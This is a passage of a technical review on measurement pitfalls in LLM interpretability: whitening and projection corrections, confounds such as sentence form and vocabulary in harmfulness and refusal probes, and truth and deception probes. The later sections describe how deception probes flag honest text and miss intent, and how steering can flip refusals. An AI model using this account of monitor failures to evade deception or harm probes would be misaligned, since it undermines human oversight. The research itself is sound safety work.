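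Whitening also amplifies noise in directions with little variance. Suppose that two classes lie four within-class standard deviations apart, enough for nearly perfect separation, and that a researcher estimates their difference twice from independent sets of 128 texts per class. In 4,096 whitened dimensions, the squared length of the true difference is $4^2 = 16$. The noise in each estimate adds about $2 \times 4096/128 = 64$. The expected cosine between the two estimates is therefore about

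$$\frac{16}{16+64} = 0.2$$

even though both estimate the same direction and the covariance is known exactly. A whitened cosine of 0.2 between two different concepts could mean that they are identical. Split-half cosines should therefore go through the same whitening as the comparison itself.

### Two uses with very different samples

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses whitened cosines to study why training on harmless mathematics and code made two Qwen2.5 models less safe. The safety direction contrasts a fixed refusal with a compliant answer to each of 520 harmful prompts. The reasoning direction contrasts correct solutions with the model's own wrong ones. The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7B model. Its absolute value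 averaged about 0.13, and it reached −0.75 near the last layer of the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that improving reasoning slightly reduces safety.

Zhu and colleagues estimated a separate covariance for each layer from 600 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They then added the usual constant, a ridge term of $10^{-3}$, to every variance. The activations have 2,048 coordinates in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger one, but 600 samples can vary in at most 599 directions. In the remaining 1,449 or 2,985 directions, the variance is just the ridge term. They report that the largest variance is less than 400,000 times the smallest, so the computation is numerically stable. But a component in an unsampled direction can count up to 400,000 times as much as an equal one along the most variable direction, so the result may depend heavily on directions about which the prompts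 contain no information. Repeating the analysis with more prompts or a larger ridge term would show whether the sign stays negative.

The reference sample also differs from the texts used to compute the two directions, since the covariance comes from the ends of prompts and both directions come from the ends of complete answers. Whitening also can't remove a difference in writing style. The correct solutions are reference answers and the wrong ones are the model's own text, so the reasoning direction partly reflects a difference between two kinds of author.

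The paper's behavioural evidence is stronger than its evidence from cosine similarities. Prompts whose activations moved further from the safety direction during training also showed larger increases in harmfulness, with rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.28. Penalising movement along the direction during training cut the share of harmful prompts that the smaller model fulfilled from 20.3% to 10.0%, the same as before training, and cut the larger model's share from 25.3% to 11.3%.

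Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) had far more data for whitening in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. They estimated the whitening matrix for each model from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and their transformer models have only 768 coordinates. They studied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures, for instance, whether flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words. The test subtracts a word's average cosine with unpleasant words from its average cosine with pleasant ones. This subtraction would cancel a constant added to every cosine, but not the effect of unequal variance.

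Whitening lowered the mean cosine between random GPT-2 vectors from 0.997 to nearly zero. Across seven models and ten bias tests, it switched more than 30% of the 70 results between significant and non-significant, strengthening some associations and weakening others. In the most anisotropic models, whitened similarities also agreed better with standard similarity benchmarks, which supports using whitening to measure word similarity there. The bias tests have no known correct answers, so the changed results show that conclusions depend on whitening, but not that each new conclusion is right.

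### Projecting out what varies in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues removed a few directions instead of rescaling all of them. They had Claude write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged each emotion's activations from the 50th token onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that explained half of the variance in those activations and projected them out of the emotion vectors.

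This is the projection from Mu and Viswanath's *All-but-the-Top*, with the components chosen on neutral text. Using neutral text preserves emotional content as long as the neutral transcripts don't vary in that content. The projection removes word frequency only if frequency is among the strongest components. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it reduced token-to-token fluctuations, but their qualitative findings also held without it. They still expect some confounds from the stories to remain.

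After correction, the vectors for opposite emotions such as joy and sadness had negative cosine similarity, and the first principal component of the full set correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, because they expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might produce similar structure. A test that changed only a number in the prompt is better evidence that the vectors track meaning. When a user reported taking Tylenol, the vector for "terrified" responded more strongly to a dangerous dose than to a safe one.

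If researchers suspect a confound, they can remove it directly. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues found that projecting out distracting directions, such as word length, made parallelograms like man–woman–king–queen much clearer in model representations. Researchers could remove a frequency direction in the same way.

### The same geometry from random concepts

A correction can also produce the pattern that researchers are looking for. The main example concerns the output vectors in a model's prediction head. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training doesn't determine angles between these vectors, since a matrix and its inverse can cancel as in Cain's experiments. They proposed that concepts which can vary independently, such as language and gender, should be at right angles.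 With some further assumptions, this leads to a "causal inner product":

$$\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}\rangle_C = \mathbf{a}^\top\,\text{Cov}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})^{-1}\,\mathbf{b}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is the output vector of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, so rare and common tokens count equally. The assumptions leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all these numbers to 1 and say they have no principle that picks out a unique choice.

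"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including word frequency, which was estimated from synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". After whitening, the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but those for related concepts, such as verb forms, still overlapped.

In a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that making a model more likely to mention an animal shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird. The vector for "animal" should then be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They estimated vectors in Gemma-2B for 593 noun categories from the dictionary WordNet and found cosines near zero, as predicted, but only with whitening.

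In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not show this geometry, including a random one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". These categories produced the same orthogonality, and so did animal categories with random, untrained output vectors. Words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis, where the researchers expected negative values.

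They explain that when the vocabulary is no larger than the number of dimensions, whitening can make every token's vector exactly orthogonal to every other, and any invented hierarchy will then pass the test. Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so exact orthogonality is impossible. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02, which is close enough to zero to produce nearly the same result.

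Nested categories supply the rest of the explanation, as Park and colleagues show in an appendix. Suppose that all word vectors are orthogonal with squared length $L$, that $\mathbf{v}_A$ is the average of $N$ animal words, and that $\mathbf{v}_M$ is the average of the mammals among them. Then

$$(\mathbf{v}_M-\mathbf{v}_A)\cdot\mathbf{v}_A = \frac{L}{N}-\frac{L}{N} = 0$$

The result is zero because the mammal words are also in the animal average. Their meaning plays no part.

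Park and colleagues tested this by shuffling the output vectors among the words. When they used every word in each category, the orthogonality remained after shuffling, which supports the critique. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the mammal sample was no longer a subset of the animal sample. The cosines for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near zero. Nesting alone therefore doesn't explain the orthogonality found with the real vectors.

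Another of their controls, replacing the parent category with a random one, is less informative. It gave cosines far from zero, which they take as evidence against a high-dimensional artifact. But if $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between $\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ is −0.71, because $\mathbf{p}$ appears in both.

The paper does not cite the critique, but it contains better evidence than the angles. Words left out of the estimation projected onto their category's vector as predicted, and the effect disappeared after shuffling. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the model's scores for animal words relative to plant words by 5.1, while the average change between mammals and reptiles was only −0.06. The disagreement about joy and sadness is partly about definitions. In Park and colleagues' theory, a "sadness" vector separates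 sad words from all others, so joyful words should score zero. Random words should too, so the plot can't confirm the theory.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | What it removes | What it may wrongly remove | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting an average | The shared offset | Anything that all the compared concepts have in common | Several directions share one reference set |
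| Projecting out neutral components | The strongest variation in neutral text | Parts of the concept that lie along it | The confound is weak in neutral text |
| Whitening activations | Unequal variance in the reference sample | A real relation carried by highly variable directions | The sample is small or comes from different texts |
| Whitening output vectors | Unequal variance across the vocabulary | Similarity or opposition between concepts | Random categories would give the same result |

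Noise pulls whitened cosines towards zero, so a high value is usually more informative than a low one. A low cosine between two safety traits is evidence that they are separate only if independent estimates of each trait have a high cosine with each other. Showing that the traits are related requires datasets matched for word frequency, because a frequency gap in both datasets can survive any of these corrections.

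## Harmfulness and refusal directions

Researchers who look for a harmfulness or refusal direction usually take their harmful and harmless requests from different collections. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* contrasts 450 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions for safety tests, with 450 from Alpaca. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AdvBench and two similar sets with Alpaca. The harmful and harmless requests then differ in topic, vocabulary, sentence form and authorship as well as in harm.

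Vocabulary alone is often enough to predict whether a text is labeled harmful. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). On sentiment it reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that uses activations, because the meaning of a phrase like "not bad" depends on how its words combine. To show that a direction tracks harm, researchers need examples whose labels can't be predicted from words or phrasing.

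### Probes that learned the dataset

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues tested harmfulness probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. Its input was the last layer's activation at the last token of a request. The researchers trained the probes on harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from one of two other collections, then tested them on datasets not used in training. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models, in percent.

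| Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100 | 79–88 | 11–31 | 12–43 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99 | 89–95 | 0–8 | 0–15 |

The probes classified nearly all the new data as harmless, including most of the harmful requests. An accuracy close to 0% is far worse than guessing, so the probes had learned a cue that predicted the wrong label on the new data. Sentence form is a likely candidate, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that only separated questions from commands would do very well on its own datasets but label AdvBench harmless. A poorly placed threshold may also have contributed, and AUROC scores on the new datasets would show how much.

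For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, and mostly above 95%. The probes could therefore have succeeded by using vocabulary, but this result doesn't show that they did.

In the next test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace harmful terms in the requests with harmless ones, such as "bomb" with "bread", while preserving grammar and length. They then had it rephrase the cleaned requests without changing their meaning. All the requests in both groups are harmless, so any that a probe flags are false positives.

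| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, rephrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 76% | 17% | 76% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 79% | 4% | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74% | 0.2% | 64% | 0% |

Across four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned requests as harmful, so they were clearly responding to something other than harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was instructional phrasing, because the false alarms mostly disappeared when the phrasing changed.

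The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The same kind of probe had labelled most unfamiliar text harmless, whatever its content, so any rewrite that made a request look less like the training data could have had this effect. Rephrasing the original harmful requests too would have shown whether the probes depended on phrasing, because probes that did would have stopped flagging them. The cleaned requests were also edited copies of the harmful dataset, so many probably resembled examples that the probe had learned to classify as harmful. Some were also odd, because the instructions asked for replacements that sounded like the original words.

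In a final test, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process (a running program).

Wang and colleagues tried logistic regression and a small neural network, early and middle layers, and base models without chat training, and all of them failed in similar ways. Probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98% on the original datasets. The model has done little processing by that layer, so shallow cues were probably enough to separate these datasets.

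The models did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the answers were correct at least 96.5% of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench. The models therefore have information about harm that the probes missed, so the probes' errors are more likely to come from their training examples than from the models' activations.

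### When both classes contain alarming words

The harmless questions in that last test come from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that also contains harmful counterparts with the same alarming words. For example, it includes both "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", which a classifier that responds only to the word "kill" can't tell apart.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest using activations averaged over the last eight tokens, and tested them on prompt types left out of training. A second test used OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. The best text-only classifier used for comparison counted sequences of three to five characters.

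| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | False alarms on alarming but harmless OR-Bench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.73 | 0.64 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 29% |

The probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, so their success there doesn't depend only on alarming words. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm.

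Even the margin on XSTest is hard to interpret. The text-only classifier had to learn what each word signals from a few hundred prompts, whereas activations already reflect what words mean. A probe could do better by using the similarity between "person" and "neighbour", without using how "kill" and "person" combine into a request. A baseline that averages static word embeddings would help to separate the effect of word meanings from the effect of combining them.

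The probes' thresholds also transferred badly from XSTest to OR-Bench. Thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench requests. Wang and colleagues' very low accuracies may therefore overstate how much information their probes had lost.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that models represent harm in context. Although their direction came from contrasting single harm words with neutral ones, it separated the harmful XSTest prompts from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998. "Kill" was the most influential word in both groups, so the rest of the sentence must have changed how the models processed it.

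*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares harm and alarming wording as predictors of refusal. It sorts prompts into four groups of 120: harmful prompts with and without words from a fixed list of alarming terms, and harmless prompts with and without an alarming tone. In a logistic regression, the coefficient was 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming wording, which means that harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 170 and alarming wording by about 9. The refusal direction was also closer to a direction for harmful content than to one for alarming wording, with absolute cosines of 0.34 and 0.13.

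Both factors matter, and harm appears to matter more. But both harmful groups came from AdvBench, while the harmless ones came from XSTest and Alpaca, so the coefficient for harm would also include the effect of anything else that distinguishes AdvBench, such as its sentence form.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

A probe for a narrower concept might be less prone to confounds. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, data theft and weapons. Each probe used ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. In Llama-3.1 8B, the probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data and 65% on new datasets.

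Shah and colleagues ran the probes on 300 prompts from a dataset used to study toxic text and ranked the words by score to find out what activated the probes. Some of the top words fit their category, but the top ten for employment scams also included "say", "top", "stopped" and "high". The weapons probe gave "the" a score of 0.94 out of 1, slightly higher than the 0.88 it gave "terrorism".

The word lists for different categories also overlap heavily. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". These probes evidently respond to something their categories have in common. The high score for "the" may reflect a sentence that concerns terrorism or reads like a news report. Rarity alone can't explain the overlap, because "the" is the most common word in English.

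Shah and colleagues interpret the overlap differently. In all but one layer, a single direction accounts for at least 95% of the squared length of the 55 probe vectors, which they take as evidence that harmfulness has a nearly one-dimensional representation. But all 55 probes share the same kind of harmless examples. If $n$ vectors have equal length and an average cosine of $c$ with one another, their main direction accounts for roughly

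$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n}$$

of the total. Unrelated differences that share a reference set can have cosines of about 0.5, which gives 51% for 55 vectors. Reaching 95% takes an average cosine of about 0.95. The shared harmless examples are therefore not enough to explain the result, but the harmful prompts also come from a single collection of questions. Their common direction could combine harm with the difference between those questions and Alpaca's instructions. Probes for 55 harmless topics, trained on questions in the same style, would show how much of the common direction has nothing to do with harm.

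### Commands, statements and rare words

An experiment posted on a forum in May 2026 tested the effect of sentence form. The author used 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a harmful and a harmless topic, and each topic was written as both a command and a statement. In one set, the commands are requests for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and the statements describe the two objects. The author matched the sentences for word count and grammatical structure, then measured all 80 along a refusal–compliance direction in nine models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to Llama-3.1 8B.

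The results use partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared deviations. The average over the nine models was 0.638 for form and 0.083 for content. These averages imply that switching a sentence from command to statement changed its score about four times as much as switching its topic between harmful and harmless. Form had a significant effect in all nine models and content in five.

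The direction came from 15 pairs of stock phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course". It was the first principal component of the differences between the paired phrases' activations, after averaging over each phrase's tokens. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues comes instead from harmful and harmless requests. Stock refusals and agreements are different kinds of sentence, so a strong effect of form is unsurprising. Several of the models also had no chat training and seldom refuse anything.

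Using principal components adds a further problem, because the method normally subtracts the average before looking for variation. Applied to a set of differences, it would discard the average difference, which is what a difference of means keeps. This could also explain why, in a follow-up test, a second direction built from 20 pairs of commands that differed only in content still had an effect size of 0.613 for form and 0.006 for content. If the method removed the average harmful–harmless difference, this result would be weak evidence about whether the models represent harm.

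The author also found that the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of the sets, and suggests that rare, specialised words like "bomb" and "ransomware" move a sentence away from typical instructions. The post includes no word-frequency measurements to support this, and rarity is a poor explanation for the leading example because "bomb" is more common than "candle" in ordinary English. The ordering is also not necessarily surprising, since the author describes high scores as typical of text that leads to compliant answers, and harmful requests should score lower on such a scale.

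The experiment shows that sentence form can dominate a direction built from stock phrases, but it doesn't show how much form contributes to a direction built from requests. Researchers could use the same design to measure that. They would first check whether their original harmful and harmless requests contain equal shares of commands and questions, then score the same four-way sets along the difference of means between those requests.

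### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A direction that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers could represent harmfulness or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused.

They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last formatting token after it. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones separately. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused.

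| Request | At the end of the instruction, closer to | At the last formatting token, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The activations at the end of the instruction thus group by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt group by whether the model refuses it. Alternatively, the model may misjudge the harmful instructions it accepts and the harmless ones it refuses, so the activations at the end of the prompt may still represent whether it judges the instruction harmful.

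*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a steering experiment that adds a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the right answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two vectors therefore have different effects, although either one can make a model refuse a harmless request. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2.

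Steering with the harmfulness and refusal directions has different effects, which is stronger evidence that they represent different concepts than their low cosine similarity is. The two directions come from different token positions, where activations may differ for many reasons, so even two directions for the same concept could have a low cosine similarity.

Harmless requests that models refused were closer to the harmless group than to the harmful one, which also counts against a simple vocabulary explanation. Models often refuse such requests because they sound alarming. If the harmfulness direction tracked only alarming words, these requests should have been closer to the harmful group.

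The harmfulness direction is still a difference between two sets of requests, so it could partly reflect their topics. A vector for crime-related topics could also make a model say "Certainly" when asked about harm. The reading position matters too, because instructions end in different words, while the formatting tokens after them stay the same. Chang and colleagues tested a harm direction in many small models and found that the instruction's last token explained most of the direction's scores in nearly all of them. A separate representation of harm could still exist, but the two sets should have matching final tokens when the direction is read at the end of the instruction.

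*HARC* (2026) builds on the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions with a training method that links them. Testing whether such training generalises could provide further evidence about what the harmfulness direction represents.

### What an "unsafe" vector contains

If a direction mixes several concepts, it should be possible to separate them. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, did this for a vector that contrasts unsafe and safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with severity ratings. They matched each activation from an unsafe answer with the most similar activation from the safe answers and subtracted the safe one. They then trained an SAE with 16 features to reconstruct these differences. To interpret each feature, they steered the model with it on general instructions and had GPT-5.4 describe how the responses changed.

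In the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B, some of the resulting components corresponded to cyberattacks, explosives, human trafficking, misinformation and references to social media. Others made responses describe the topic as illegal or strictly regulated. A vector labelled "unsafe" therefore combined several harmful topics with the language of objecting to them.

Hiramatsu and colleagues also measured how consistent each vector's effects were. They used the vector to steer responses to 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each response, and computed the average cosine similarity between the names. A higher score means that the vector introduces more similar concepts across responses.

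| Model and depth | Original "unsafe" vector | Average component |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, middle | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three quarters | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, middle | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, three quarters | 0.16 | 0.29 |

In three of the four cases, the components were more consistent than the original vector, as expected if the original is a mixture. The exception was the middle layer of Qwen, where the original vector mostly introduced cyberattacks, so calling it a general "unsafe" direction would have been wrong.

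We can't tell from the components whether the vector also encodes word frequency or style, because language models discarded some components before the comparison. They removed those that seemed unrelated to the dataset, had unclear effects or duplicated others, and would probably have removed a component for rare words. Hiramatsu and colleagues also found that this selection accounts for part of the gain in consistency.

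A parallel test, which split a vector for medical text in Llama into components, suggests that a single word can form its own component. One component was described as frequent use of the word "patients". Researchers could check for frequency confounds by keeping all 16 components and comparing the frequency of the words that each one promotes.

### Has anyone controlled for word frequency?

None of these studies matched harmful and harmless requests for word frequency or removed frequency from the resulting direction. They controlled only for related properties, such as alarming words, grammar, phrasing and sentence length.

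Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether word frequency confounds refusal directions. They appended each of 71,583 words to harmless prompts and measured how far the word moved the model's activation along their refusal-linked direction. In Qwen3.5 4B, a word's frequency, length and number of tokens together explained 17% of the variance in these movements, while its input vector explained 53%. Frequency therefore can't explain most of the variance, at least not linearly. But the input vector may encode frequency, and the 17% combines the effects of frequency, length and number of tokens.

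Some individual words also suggest that the direction picks up more than harm. "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" moved the activations strongly but didn't make the model refuse. Rarity might explain "phytoplankton", though a technical topic could explain both. Later processing must produce most of the movement, rather than the word's own activation, because when Zhang and colleagues measured each word alone along the direction, the correlation with its effect in a prompt was between −0.35 and 0.04.

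They did match words by frequency in one control, which replaced an uninfluential word, chosen from a limited frequency range, with a synonym. This controlled the behavioural comparison but not the direction itself. The same experiments also show how hard it is to change vocabulary while preserving meaning. An independent language model judged that only 61% of the main rewrites of harmless prompts preserved the original request. Among those, replacing the influential word lowered refusal by 2 to 16 percentage points, compared with 3 to 28 points for all rewrites.

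The study also offers a way to build better contrast sets. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly trained a word-count classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and kept the half of the harmful prompts that it separated least well. This filter removes obvious vocabulary cues and should reduce frequency differences too. But they used it to select harmful test prompts, not to build a harmful-minus-harmless direction.

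To test this directly, researchers could calculate the average and lowest word frequency of each request in the usual datasets, then select harmful and harmless requests that match on both measures, sentence form and final token. If the difference of means from the matched requests had a high cosine with the original direction, relative to the split-half cosines of both, frequency would have contributed little to it. Researchers could then use both directions to score harmless requests, each written once with common words and once with rare synonyms. The two versions should score nearly the same on a direction that tracks harm.

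## Deception and evaluation-awareness probes

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may track how likely the text is. For example, "Toronto" occurs near "Canada" far more often than "Chicago" does, and a language model gives "The city of Toronto is in Canada" a higher probability than "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Word frequency is a less obvious confound for truth than for harm, because a false statement, like the one about Chicago, need not contain unusual words.

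### Likely text and true text

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In logarithms, this becomes a sum:

$$\log P(w_1,\ldots,w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})$$

A word's frequency is roughly its average probability over all contexts, and its probability in any one context can be much higher or lower. For example, "giraffe" is rare overall but likely after "The tallest living animal is the".

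Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also correlated the truth of their statements with the log probability that the largest model gave them:

| Statements about | Plain | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

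The sign flips because the likeliest country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the statement false.

As a control, Marks and Tegmark built a set of 10,000 texts that make no factual claims. Each text ends with either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on this set can learn only how likely the ending is and whatever correlates with that, probably including the last token's frequency. These probes were accurate on plain translations but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The models must therefore represent something about truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

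The control shows that a likelihood direction can't substitute for a truth direction. It doesn't rule out that a truth direction partly tracks likelihood, and one built only from plain city statements probably does. Marks and Tegmark reduced this problem by pooling statements with their negations. "Paris is in France" is then labelled true and "Paris is not in France" false, so every pair of names appears once under each label. The frequency of the names and the strength of the association between city and country therefore cancel exactly in a difference of means. Probes trained on the pooled statements generalised better to other datasets than probes trained on the plain ones.

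A newer check asks how much of a probe's accuracy the wording alone can explain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trains classifiers on short sequences of letters and words and treats their accuracy as a floor. The probe's score is then the share of the remaining range that it covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The floor was near chance for most of the truth datasets. But it reached 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that compare two numbers, because a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe's success within those datasets therefore means very little. The published probes far outperformed the floor when Garg trained on one kind of statement and tested on another. With training on number comparisons and testing on plain translations, the floor was 0.49 and the probes reached 0.97, which gives $U = 0.94$. With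 training on city statements and their negations and testing on negated translations, the floor was 0.50 and the probes reached 0.96 to 0.99.

This baseline measures wording and can't detect text probability, but the correlations in the table help to show whether probability could explain the probe's accuracy. On plain translations, truth and probability nearly coincide, so a probe that relied only on probability could also score well. On negated translations, true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, so such a probe should score below 50%. Text probability therefore can't explain an accuracy of 96% or more.

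Other papers draw more cautious conclusions about truth probes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that probes with only true and false classes find directions that partly reflect truth but are confounded by spurious correlations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

### Steering with a likelihood direction

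The likely-text control gave a less reassuring result for steering. Marks and Tegmark showed the models a translation, asked whether it was true or false, and added or subtracted a difference-of-means direction. An effect of 0 means the answer didn't change, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

| Text used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
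|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark call the likelihood direction a surprisingly good baseline, though weaker than the truth directions. This is true for most of their table, but the likelihood direction beat three of the four truth directions at making the 70B model accept false statements, and it fell far behind only at making it reject true ones. They suggest it worked because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on these translations. Steering on negated translations would test this explanation, since pushing towards "likely" should then make the model's answers worse.

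### Honest text that sets off deception probes

Deception is harder to label than truth, because people also say false things without trying to mislead anyone. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained two linear deception probes on Llama-3.3 70B, and several later studies build on these probes. They trained the first on pairs of conversations in which the model's reply is the same factual statement. The system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. They left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the part used for training may be only "The blue whale is the". They trained the second probe on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

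In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both probes on replies that sound deceptive but mislead nobody, so every alarm in this table is a false positive.

| Honest replies | Share flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, an actor's recital | 87–100% |
| Statements by a medieval peasant | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (paired-prompt probe) |
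| Statements by a visiting alien, paraphrases and translations of a lie | Below 36% |

In a recital, the model plays an actor who says a line such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The reply matches a real lie from the role-play data word for word, and only the situation differs. Both probes flagged nearly all of these recitals, so they clearly weren't detecting an intention to deceive.

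The lower rates are harder to interpret. Translations also reproduce a lie, yet they set off few alarms. The change of language may contribute, as may the comment on tone and meaning that follows the translation in the printed example, because averaging scores over the whole reply would dilute the lie. In the printed alien example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a low alarm rate is unsurprising. The peasant replies are more informative. The paired-prompt probe flagged only 4% of them, although the printed example claims that the human eye can see evil spirits, so that probe doesn't respond to every false statement.

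Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes detect role-play, false information or text merely related to deception, and they limit this conclusion to these two probes. Some of the alarms may also not be errors, depending on what a probe is for. In a game of "wrong answers only", the model gives a false answer although it could give the right one. A probe for deliberate falsehoods might reasonably flag that answer, but a probe for deceptive intent should not.

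### The wording of the training prompt

If the paired-prompt method captured deception in general, it shouldn't matter much how the system prompt describes honesty and deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompt, layer, set of facts and rule for choosing tokens. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3 70B.

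| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
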